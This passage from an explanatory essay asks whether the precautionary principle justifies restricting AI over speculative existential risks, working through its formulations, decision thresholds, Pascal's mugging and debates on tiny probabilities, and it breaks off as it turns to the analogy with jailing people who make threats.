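# Does the precautionary principle apply to speculative risks from AI?

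## What is the argument, and what does the precautionary principle say?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has established that the harm is real. The idea developed in environmental policy. In the 1970s, West German lawmakers appealed to a *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, when they restricted pollutants that they suspected of damaging forests, and the English name translates the German one. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) dates the first international recognition to 1982, when the UN General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature. Treaties on the climate, biodiversity and marine pollution followed. The principle's application to artificial intelligence is more recent. Munthe's encyclopedia entry *Precautionary Principle*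 (2020) lists AI among the technologies to which ethicists have applied the idea.

The precautionary principle is harder to apply to AI than to a pesticide. Much of the debate is about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate a rate. People who want restrictions now reply that society doesn't wait for proof of harm in other areas. For example, courts jail people for threatening violence, even if they haven't yet carried it out. The comparison with criminal law has problems, but the argument for acting before there is proof doesn't depend on it. Critics answer that the feared harms are too speculative, that the probabilities are guesses, and that restricting AI has dangers of its own.

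### The argument, premise by premise

Stripped of its examples, the argument runs like this:

1. Society rightly acts against some serious threats before anyone has proved that the harm will come.
2. Advanced AI may pose such a threat.
3. So lack of proof is no reason to leave advanced AI unrestricted.

The argument is modest and depends mostly on its first premise. Anyone who says "nobody has proved that AI is dangerous, so leave it alone" is relying on a general rule that nothing should be restricted until it is proven harmful. One good counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, and this one has many. For example, a city closes a bridge when an engineer finds a crack that might spread. The premise about AI then only has to show that AI belongs in the discussion. A critic can fall back on a narrower rule, for instance that an unprecedented danger needs proof even though a cracked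 bridge doesn't. That rule might be right, but the critic has to argue for it rather than repeat that there is no proof.

Notice how little the conclusion commits anyone to. An employer who agrees that lacking a degree is no reason to turn an applicant away has not thereby hired her. To get from "lack of proof is no reason to leave AI unrestricted" to "governments should restrict AI", a supporter needs at least five more premises:

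4. The evidence makes the harm probable enough, given how bad it would be, to justify acting.
5. The proposed restriction would make the harm less likely or less severe.
6. The costs and dangers of the restriction, including the benefits of AI that it delays, are smaller than the harm that it prevents.
7. No milder measure would do about as well.
8. Acting now is better than waiting to learn more.

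Any of these could be false even if the original argument is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, and that a national licensing scheme drives the riskiest work abroad, where the chance is still 2%. Lack of proof would still be a bad reason for leaving AI alone, but the scheme would achieve nothing.

The word "may" in the premise about AI is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody has ruled out the danger, which is true of nearly everything, or that there is decent evidence for it. Precautionary principles include a place to specify how much evidence is required, which is a good reason to bring them in.

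### The parts of a precautionary principle

The philosopher Neil Manson argued that every formulation of the principle has the same three parts: a harm condition (he calls it the "damage condition"), which sets how bad a possible outcome must be; a knowledge condition, which sets how well supported the possibility must be; and a remedy, the action that the principle permits or requires once both conditions hold. Turner and Hartzell (2004) use his analysis to examine one formulation in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats all three parts as adjustable and gives two versions to show the range. In one, the mere possibility of irreversible harm justifies a ban, while in the other, some scientific evidence of irreversible harm justifies switching to an alternative, if a feasible one exists. A person could easily accept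 one of these precautionary principles and find the other absurd.

Three texts recur in this literature. Governments adopted Principle 15 as part of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains a non-binding statement by 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists. The European Commission's communication gives guidance on the principle, which the EC Treaty named but did not define.

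| | United Nations, Rio, 1992 | Science and Environmental Health Network, Wingspread, 1998 | European Commission, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment | Effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health that may breach the chosen level of protection |
| Knowledge condition | A "threat", short of full scientific certainty | A "threat", with some causal links not fully established | Reasonable grounds for concern after a preliminary scientific evaluation |
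| Remedy | Cost-effective measures, which states may not postpone for lack of certainty | Precautionary measures of an unnamed kind, after a look at all alternatives, including no action | Anything from funding research to a ban, in proportion to the chosen level of protection and open to review |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity | Case by case |

None of the three texts mentions AI. Principle 15 concerns environmental degradation, so applying it to a computer program extends it by analogy. The Commission had the environment and health in mind, and a pandemic that someone designed with an AI model's help would presumably count as a threat to health. The Wingspread group took the broadest view and wanted a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors".

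Suppose a company plans to train a new frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time, and a respected minority of biologists believes that it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, though nobody has shown this. Under the Rio wording, stretched to cover this case, a government could not postpone cheap safety tests on the ground that the danger is unproven, but it could postpone them for another reason. The Wingspread wording requires some precaution without specifying what it is or who must take it, and the company has to make the case for safety. European Commission officials would start with a scientific evaluation "as complete as possible". They would have to take the minority seriously if its credibility and reputation were recognised, and they would then make what the communication calls a political decision. They might order provisional limits, fund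 research or do nothing, which the communication accepts as a legitimate response.

All three are vaguest about the knowledge condition. Turner and Hartzell point out that if any faint indication counts as a threat of harm, every risky activity triggers the principle, but if a threat requires solid evidence, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was invented for. The Commission's phrase about reasonable grounds for concern is the most serious attempt of the three to set a standard between these extremes, but two officials could read the same file on the virus and still disagree about whether the grounds were reasonable.

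### Weak, strong and burden-shifting versions

The weak version of the principle holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Principle 15 is the standard example, and as Turner and Hartzell observe, it requires very little. A government can take no precautions and still comply, as long as its stated reason is something other than scientific uncertainty, such as lack of money or lack of interest.

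In its milder form, the strong version of the principle requires someone to act when the harm and knowledge conditions hold. In its harsher form, it requires the activity to stop until someone has shown that it is safe enough. Munthe thinks the ethically interesting idea is close to the harsher form: society has reason to prevent an activity that may do great harm, unless someone has shown that its risks are not too serious.

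A third version changes only who has to produce the evidence. People often confuse it with the strong version, partly because the Wingspread statement calls for precautionary measures in one sentence and places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity in the next. Turner and Hartzell show that the first sentence does not imply the second. "Precautionary measures should be taken" does not specify who should take them or pay for them, so the public might end up doing both.

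Burden-shifting is also older and more ordinary than the quarrel over the principle suggests. Many countries already treat drugs, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until the manufacturer has done the scientific work, and the European Commission describes this as one way of applying precaution, while refusing to make it a general rule. How much such a rule bites depends on the standard of proof. If an AI company had to show that its model was no more helpful to a would-be poisoner than a library, it might manage that in a few months of testing. If it had to show that the model could never contribute to any disaster, it would fail forever, and the burden-shifting rule would have become a ban under another name. (The Commission says that precautionary measures must not aim at zero risk.)

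The argument about AI supports only the weak version of the principle, but supporters and critics both tend to switch versions partway through. A supporter who gets agreement that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, and then calls for a halt to training until developers have proved safety, has moved to the harsh end of the strong version without arguing for it. Critics also switch versions when they answer the weak claim by objecting that a rule of "ban it until proven safe" would have stopped every useful invention. That may be true, but the weak claim doesn't include that rule.

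A well-known objection, which Steel calls the dilemma objection, is that the principle fails in both its weak and strong versions. The weak version is said to be true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The strong version is said to be incoherent, because precautions carry risks of their own and so the principle can forbid the precautions it recommends. The charge of incoherence needs a longer answer, but the charge of triviality seems overstated. Steel replies that the weak version rules out any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse, which gives it some content if real institutions do get paralysed.

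The case studies in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* show that influential people say "we can't act until we are sure" and get away with it. The report puts the gap between the early research on smoking and lung cancer and proper government action at more than 40 years, with commercial and political interests resisting throughout. The agency promotes the precautionary principle, and most of its case studies are about hazards that turned out to be real, so they don't show how often demands for more proof are justified. A principle that takes away the excuse of uncertainty is worth having, but it is a long way short of a policy on AI.

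### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

So far, "uncertainty" has covered several different situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes them by what the decision-maker lacks, and notes that writers use the labels differently.

In the technical sense, *risk* means that we know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. For example, someone who buys one ticket in a 200-ticket raffle with a single prize has a 1 in 200 chance of winning.

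Under *deep uncertainty*, the probabilities are unknown or informed people dispute them, and sometimes they dispute the possible outcomes too. For example, two competent surgeons might look at the same scans of a patient's bad back and give her quite different odds that an operation will help. It's not obvious that she should average their estimates and treat the result as a known probability.

With *ignorance*, one cannot even list the possible outcomes. Someone who signs a contract in a language he can't read is in this position. He can't assign a probability to each consequence, because he doesn't know what the consequences are.

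Ordinary expected-value reasoning multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so it requires known probabilities, like those in a raffle. Philosophers and economists have proposed other rules for cases where the probabilities are unknown, such as maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The distinction also affects whether a precautionary principle applies at all. The European Commission divides risk assessment into identifying the hazard, describing how it causes harm, estimating who would be exposed to it and combining these into an overall estimate. Its communication addresses deep uncertainty, where the last step fails. Under ignorance the first step fails, so the Commission's principle does not apply, because it presupposes that someone has identified the potentially harmful effects. The European Environment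 Agency goes further. Its definition explicitly covers ignorance, and the agency counts novelty, meaning a low ratio of knowledge to ignorance, among the features that may justify precaution.

Warnings about AI come in both kinds. "This model could help an amateur make a virus" identifies a hazard whose probability people can dispute. "We have no idea what a system much smarter than us would do" is an admission of ignorance, and someone who relies on it needs the Agency's broader principle, or something like it, rather than the Commission's. Speakers tend to switch from one kind to the other within a paragraph, so it's worth asking which they mean.

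### Two meanings of "total evidence"

When a critic says that the evidence on AI is incomplete and a supporter says that we must go by the evidence as a whole, they are probably using "total evidence" in different senses, though they may seem to disagree about one thing.

One sense comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Under his requirement of total evidence, anyone judging how probable something is should use all the relevant evidence they already have. The other sense is complete evidence, meaning the evidence that would settle the question. Carnap's rule does not require complete evidence, and it could hardly do so, since a question that the evidence has settled no longer needs a probability.

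A medical case with made-up numbers shows the difference. A patient belongs to a group in which 10% have a certain cancer. Her scan is positive, a result four times as common among people with the cancer as among people without it. Her blood test is negative, a result four times as common among people without the cancer as among those with it. The two tests' errors are unrelated. The odds of cancer start at 1 to 9. The scan alone multiplies them by four, giving 4 to 9, or about 31%. The blood test alone divides them by four, giving 1 to 36, or about 3%. With both results, the factors cancel and the probability is 10% again.

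A doctor who tells the patient "31%" based only on the scan, or "3%" based only on the blood test, reports a genuine result but breaks Carnap's rule. A doctor who uses both results and says "10%" follows the rule, even though she hasn't done the biopsy that would settle the matter. She can also recommend for or against treatment before the biopsy without misusing the evidence, though acting on 10% may still be a bad decision. Whether it is depends on what the treatment does to people who turn out to be healthy and on how long the biopsy takes. I. J. Good proved that getting more evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation if getting it has no downside, but waiting for a biopsy can have one.

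The European Commission makes the same distinction as Carnap in different words. Officials must examine "all the available scientific data" before any decision, but they may act before they have all the necessary knowledge. Its communication also discusses at length the world trade rules on food safety and on animal and plant health, which are similar. Under those rules, a government may adopt a provisional measure based on the pertinent information available, but it must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

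Applied to AI, Carnap's rule requires supporters and critics alike to consider all the relevant evidence. A supporter who counts each alarming laboratory result must also count the systems in daily use that have caused no catastrophe, and any reasons to doubt that behaviour in a laboratory carries over to the world. A critic must count the alarming results, the theoretical arguments, and the fact that many people who build these systems are worried about them. If this material is speculative, that is a reason to give it less weight, but not to ignore it as the second doctor ignored the scan.

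Some defenders of precaution would object that dangers deserve extra weight. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that we should give the prophecy of doom greater heed than the prophecy of bliss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar version of the principle, which assigns a harmful effect a higher probability than the same evidence would otherwise justify. Its critics reply that discounting evidence in only one direction will distort people's beliefs over time and may do more harm than good. The critics have the stronger argument, at least when the aim is to find out how likely the harm is. People can still be cautious by acting at a lower probability of harm. A patient who dreads cancer can reasonably ask for a biopsy when her chance of having it is 10%, or even 3%, but her doctor shouldn't overstate that chance because she is afraid.

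## How sure must one be before acting, and can the bar fall too low?

A patient who asks for a biopsy when her chance of cancer is 3% thinks she probably doesn't have cancer, but she may well be right to ask. The *action threshold* is the probability of harm above which acting is better than not acting. It depends on how bad each of two possible mistakes would be. A *false positive* means acting against a danger that wasn't real, and a *false negative* means failing to act against a real one.

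### How the threshold follows from the costs of error

Call the probability that the danger is real p, the loss from a false positive F, and the loss from a false negative M. Someone who acts makes a mistake only if the danger is unreal, so their expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Someone who doesn't act makes a mistake only if the danger is real, so their expected loss is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

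p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Only the ratio of F to M matters, so people can set the threshold by deciding how many mistakes of one kind they would accept to avoid one of the other, without putting a price on a life.

In a criminal court, acting means convicting, and p is the probability that the defendant is guilty. If the court counts a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then F is 10, M is 1, and the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. At that threshold, convicting and acquitting are equally bad. If eleven defendants each have a 10/11 chance of being guilty, then on average ten are guilty and one is innocent. Convicting them all leads to one wrongful conviction, a harm of 10, and acquitting them all leads to ten wrongful acquittals, also a total harm of 10.

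In an emergency room, by contrast, the worse error is failing to act. Suppose doctors count a missed heart attack as fifty times as bad as needlessly admitting a patient with chest pain. Then F is 1, M is 50, and the threshold for admission is 1/51, or about 2%. A doctor is therefore right to admit patients with a 3% chance of a heart attack, even though about 97 of every 100 such admissions will prove needless.

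The ten and the fifty are made up, but they illustrate why a lack of proof means little until we know how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A 30% probability should be enough to admit someone to hospital for a suspected heart attack, but not to convict them of a crime. Critics may be right that the case against AI would not meet a court's standard of proof, but they still have to explain why that standard should apply.

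### Measures that cost something and only partly work

The formula is simplest to apply when a precaution removes the danger completely and has no downside if the danger turns out to be real. Few precautions meet both conditions. A licensing scheme for frontier models would require money and time whether or not the models were dangerous, and it might prevent only some of the disasters.

So let C be the cost of the measure, L the loss if the harm happens, and e the fraction of that loss that the measure averts. The expected benefit is p × e × L, and the measure is worth its cost when:

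p > C / (e × L)

If C is 1, e is 0.2 and L is 1,000, the bar is 1/200, or 0.5%. Someone who is 99% sure there is no danger should still support this measure, because a 1% chance of danger is twice the bar.

This is the same formula as before. If the danger is not real, acting wastes C, so F equals C. If the danger is real, not acting gives up a saving of e × L but avoids spending C, so M equals e × L − C. Substituting these values into F / (F + M) gives C / (e × L).

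People can agree about the danger and still disagree about the measure. Two officials might both put p at 5%. One accepts the numbers above and supports the scheme. The other thinks most of the risky work would move abroad, so the scheme would avert only 0.2% of the loss, which raises the bar to 50%. If she thought it would avert only 0.05%, the bar would be 200%, so no probability of harm could justify the scheme. A third official might accept the original e but think that delaying new medicines makes the real cost 50 rather than 1, which would put his bar at 25%.

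All of this assumes that someone can estimate p well enough to use it and that the measure doesn't cause catastrophes of its own. Critics dispute both assumptions.

### Price's slogan

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wants a phrase that does for risk what "correlation is not causation" does for statistics. His rule is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

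His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the elastic seals in the booster rockets, had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch safely. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but after a NASA official said he was appalled, they overruled their engineers. NASA's management later said it had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

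*Challenger* illustrates the slogan less well than it seems to. Suppose a delay would have been a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, and would have removed the danger. The bar for delaying is then 0.1%. The engineers' figure is ten times the bar and the managers' figure is a hundredth of it, so both sides could have used the same bar and still disagreed about whether to launch, because they disagreed about p. The better lesson, which Price also draws, is to listen to the people who know the machine. He warns decision-makers against doubting experts because their message is unwelcome or because other people have an interest in discrediting them. He also admits that the parallel with AI is loose. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part that failed, and an institution had the job of hearing their warning.

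Price takes a safer standard than the shuttle's from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from an AI that threatened the species.

Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called talk of existential risk fearmongering and suggested that it suited technology companies. Price objects that they couldn't have been as sure as they sounded, since leading researchers in the field took the danger seriously and the editors had no comparable expertise on their side. He calls this kind of dismissal "little short of reckless", though he doesn't claim to know that the editors were wrong about AI.

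This is the strongest part of his paper, and a simple calculation makes it stronger. Suppose a critic thinks the arguments for AI catastrophe are worthless, but admits to being wrong about such things one time in a hundred. She thinks that if she is wrong, the chance of catastrophe might be 5%. Her overall probability is then at least 0.05%, or 5,000 times the aviation rate. She can still think the danger is small, but she can't dismiss it if the aviation rate is her standard.

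*Nature*'s editors do have a partial defence. They were complaining about attention, and an hour that a minister spends on extinction is an hour she doesn't spend on harms that AI is already doing. Price accepts that time and money are finite, but answers that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk and will handle them better together. That's plausible for a regulator who would need the same inspectors either way, but less so for a newspaper's front page, where one story pushes out another.

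### From taking a risk seriously to restricting the activity

Price's slogan sets the level of certainty needed for "taking a risk seriously". People who want AI restricted can't simply apply the same standard, because restricting something usually has far greater downsides than investigating it, and actions with greater downsides require more certainty.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000,000. A research programme costs 1 and, by giving early warning, averts a tenth of that loss on average, so the bar for funding it is a probability of 1/100,000, or 0.001%. A halt to the training of new frontier models costs 10,000 and averts half of the loss, so the bar for imposing it is 10,000/500,000, or 2%. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% is at a thousand times the bar for the research but only half the bar for the halt. She should fund the research and oppose the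 halt, and she can do both while taking the risk seriously.

Price himself shifts between the two questions in his passage on aviation, which begins with the level of safety we should aim for, moves to "acceptable" risk, and ends with the bar for taking the risk seriously. An acceptable level of risk depends on what people get in return and how much it would cost to lower it. The aviation figure is the accident rate airlines achieve, not a threshold at which regulators ground planes, and passengers accept it partly because they want to travel.

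It's also a rate per flight, and it isn't obvious whether the equivalent for AI would be a training run, a year of use, a single conversation, or something else. The choice matters because small risks add up. At 1 in 10 million, 100,000 flights a day produce a serious accident about every hundred days. Nobody would accept that if one accident would end humanity, though a single experiment with the same odds might be acceptable. The figure shows how careful people can be when they try, but it can't serve as a legal limit.

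### Do high stakes change what we should believe?

Philosophers of science discuss a related problem called *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on inconclusive evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid this risk. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

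Heather Douglas later took up the argument, and Price quotes her on the contrast between emergency rooms and courts, which the threshold formula also captures. She rejects the idea that society might excuse scientists from thinking about the consequences of their errors. We hold everyone else responsible for such consequences, which is why there are laws against reckless driving.

Scientists who can report a probability can let other people decide what to do. If a tester says "there's a 4% chance that this model would help an amateur make a virus", an official can compare the 4% with whatever bar she thinks right. This works less well when the tester has to sign a form that says "pass" or "fail". Even a tester who reports a probability must first choose how many hours to spend trying to get the dangerous answer and whether to count a half-useful answer as a success. A tester who stops early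 will miss more dangerous models, and one who counts every vague answer will raise more false alarms. Rudner and Douglas are right that testers should think about the stakes when they make such choices, but their argument gives a tester no reason to report 8% when she believes 4%.

In a 2007 article on medicine, *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?*, the philosopher Martin Peterson recommends against using the principle as a rule for medical decisions but defends it as a guide to what doctors should believe. He bases his objection to the decision rule on an impossibility theorem he published in 2005. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, a reply in the journal *Risk Analysis*, rejects some of the theorem's premises and concludes that precaution can be a rule for decisions. The threshold formulas don't depend on this dispute, since they apply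 ordinary expected-value reasoning and add no special rule for precaution.

People go wrong most easily when estimating the probability. Suppose that, based on the evidence, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.3%, and the bar for some measure is 0.5%. An official triples her estimate to 0.9% because extinction would be so terrible, and approves the measure. But she had already accounted for how terrible it would be when she put L into the formula, which is why the bar was as low as 0.5%, so she has counted the stakes twice. Her inflated estimate will also mislead anyone who uses it later, perhaps to divide a budget between AI and pandemics.

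People can sensibly be cautious about beliefs by being cautious in how they form them. Testers can search longer for signs of danger, and a committee can keep an unlikely hypothesis on its list. These actions have benefits and drawbacks, so the formula covers them, and nobody has to believe anything that the evidence doesn't support.

### Pascal's mugging

The formula is awkward because the bar falls toward zero as L grows. With C at 1 and e at 0.2, the bar is 1 in 200 when L is a thousand, 1 in 200,000 when L is a million, and 1 in 200 million when L is a billion. Some people count all the future generations who would never live among the losses from extinction. This makes L so large that the bar is practically zero, and any measure that might conceivably help will pass.

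Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, illustrates how the bar can fall too low. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had coined the name two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double its value tomorrow. Pascal refuses because he thinks there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man is honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value. Pascal sensibly replies that he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than one of 100.

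So the mugger changes his approach. He claims to have magical powers, and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for the wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day. The expected gain is 100 days, minus the one Pascal gives up. Pascal can't find a flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

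Pascal arguably should have kept lowering his probability as the promises grew. That's a good answer to a mugger, who picks the number to suit himself, but a weaker one to someone who worries about extinction, because the number of people who might live in the future doesn't depend on what she says about it. Balfour uses this difference in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, in which a stranger in a present-day pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action affects it, rather than on magic.

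Critics of precaution can say that the argument about AI is a mugging of this kind, because it would have us make a real sacrifice today for a minute chance of preventing an enormous loss. The same reasoning also supports the opposite policy. If there is a one in a quadrillion chance that restricting AI saves humanity, there may also be a one in a quadrillion chance that it leaves us without the tool that would have stopped some other disaster. Nobody can tell which chance is larger, so the formula gives no guidance.

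The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* defends concern about AI but accepts that the bar can fall too low. It argues that once people reason about chances of 1 in a sextillion, they have to consider all kinds of absurd possibilities, such as blissfully happy crabs evolving after our extinction. It adds that people tend to pick an option whose value they have overestimated, so the option that looks best is usually worse than it looks. This problem grows as the guesses become more speculative.

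### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The natural response is to ignore very small probabilities. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton defends treating them as zero, however large the prize. He named the idea after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714.

People disagree about where the cut-off should be. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* collects some proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton thinks the choice is subjective within reason, and suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion. Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion is below all three, so he would have kept his wallet under any of these rules.

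Buffon's cut-off would do a lot of harm elsewhere, though. An airline that applied it to each flight would treat a 1 in 10 million chance of a serious accident as zero and see no reason to reduce it. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million. If there is a cut-off, it has to be much lower than Buffon's.

Ignoring improbable outcomes also makes the verdict depend on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe is split into 200 equally likely scenarios. Each has a 1 in 20,000 chance, so a follower of Buffon, who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, dismisses every one and concludes that there's no danger. If he had treated them as one outcome, he would have counted the full 1%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists this dependence on description among the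 drawbacks of excluding improbable possibilities. Another drawback is that people become indifferent to how bad the excluded outcomes are. Buffon's follower would ignore a 1 in 10,001 chance of human extinction but not a 1 in 9,999 chance of a broken leg, so if he had to face one or the other, he would choose the risk of extinction.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, offer a better version. One ranks the outcomes from worst to best, rather than checking each separately, and ignores only the extreme ends of the list, except to break ties. With the same 1 in 10,000 cut-off, this leaves out the very worst of the 200 scenarios and keeps nearly all of the 1%. That fixes the problem of description, but they argue that any way of limiting the influence of tiny probabilities has a deeper problem.

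"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" gives the example of a man on his deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for an unimaginably long life and less than one chance in 10²¹ that it works. Each trade looked like an improvement, but together they left him with almost no chance of living longer, and he dies that night.

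Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unattractive implications here. On a *reckless* theory, it is better to take the final ticket, giving up a certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous. On a *timid* theory, one of the trades is not worth making, because at some point even a vast improvement can't make up for a slight loss of probability. On the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. People who ignore tiny probabilities are timid in this sense. The same choice arises for harms, and Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments against timidity are, if anything, stronger there.

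One of those arguments concerns a machine that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose it is changed so that it saves 10,000 whenever it works, except that one time in a hundred it falls short and saves only 999. That is surely better. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of lives, and it saves nobody when it falls short. If each change was an improvement, the final machine is better than the first. Yet a timid theory might imply that it isn't, because 9.9% is slightly less than 10%. These probabilities are ordinary, so timidity causes trouble well outside the cases it was meant for.

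Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, reaches a similar conclusion but is more willing to accept the alternative, fanaticism, which is close to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. He argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their decisions depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. They must also sometimes refuse to rank options the way they know they would if they learned more. He replies to people who find fanaticism absurd that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

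That does weaken the intuition against paying the mugger, but Wilkinson's own view is hard to accept. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, points out that a fanatic should in practice spend all his time pursuing tiny probabilities of infinite value, since nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible. But Cibinel (2023) argues that people who ignore tiny probabilities can't solve the problem by stating their rule more carefully, because any precise version either leads back to fanatical verdicts or makes people's preferences circular.

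Every existing theory of how to treat tiny probabilities has serious drawbacks, so it would be a mistake to base AI policy on any of them. Supporters of restricting AI are better off with an argument that doesn't need such a theory.

### When the probability isn't tiny

Many people who warn about AI think they have such an argument, because they don't believe the probability is small. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a December 2024 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and they were guessing about something unprecedented, but their median guess was far higher than 1 in 10 quadrillion.

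Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, called a figure of 10% not unreasonable but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the argument from a tiny risk and compares AI to a car heading for a cliff, not a car with faulty seatbelts. If they are right, the bar doesn't need to be low, since even someone who thought acting needlessly was as bad as failing to act would act.

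Much lower figures are still not Pascalian. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* puts the chance of extinction within ten years at perhaps 1%, and notes that this is about as common as red hair. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, a measure that did as much harm as a million deaths but averted a fifth of the expected loss would have a bar of 1 in 1,600, or about 0.06%. A 1% chance is sixteen times that. Buffon, Monton and Wilkinson could all agree about this case, because none of them would ignore a 1% chance.

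Whether 1% is enough to justify heavy-handed regulation depends on the regulation's downsides and how much of the danger it would remove. The essay's point about 1% therefore doesn't support its further claim that uncertainty about whether a technology will drive humanity extinct is enough to justify such regulation.

A high probability of catastrophe doesn't always defeat the mugging objection either. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, an online post, illustrates this with another story. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley says he will make it land on heaven if you give him your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should obviously keep your wallet, because the chance that handing it over makes any difference is negligible. In the terms used above, p is high but e is almost zero,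 and the number that matters is p × e, the chance that the measure averts the harm. If the danger is 10% and a measure removes a trillionth of it, that chance is 1 in 10 trillion. Only an enormous L could justify a burdensome measure at those odds.

How well the reply works therefore depends on what a supporter is asking for, and it works best for proposals about what whole societies should do. As a commenter on the post points out, people who cite a high probability of doom are usually assuming that governments could do something substantial about it. If that probability is 10% and a treaty would remove a fifth of the danger, the treaty has a 2% chance of averting a catastrophe, which is too high to count as Pascalian. The supporter still has to show that the treaty would work that well.

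Someone deciding whether to spend a career on AI safety can't rely on p alone, since one person's effect may be very small. Another commenter answers that small effects can add up. If 10,000 people together lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, each lowers it by one in a million on average, and it would be odd to approve of the joint effort while calling every part of it a Pascal's mugging. The argument holds if the efforts do add up, but a participant in the discussion *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* objects that some may make matters worse.

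The reply does not support the claim that the future is so vast that we should restrict AI even if it is almost certainly harmless. That claim is still a Pascal's mugging, however many researchers put the danger at 10%. Some supporters argue that the danger is 10% and then add that one in a trillion would be enough. They would do better to leave out the second claim. To persuade a critic who puts the danger at one in a trillion, they need evidence that the figure is too low, and a larger L isn't evidence of that.

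## Does jailing someone who threatens harm support restricting AI?

Some people who want AI restricted argue from an example rather than a probability. A man tells his former wife that he will burn down her house on Friday. Nobody knows whether he means it, and many people who make such threats never act on them. The police arrest him on Wednesday anyway, and hardly anyone thinks they acted too early.

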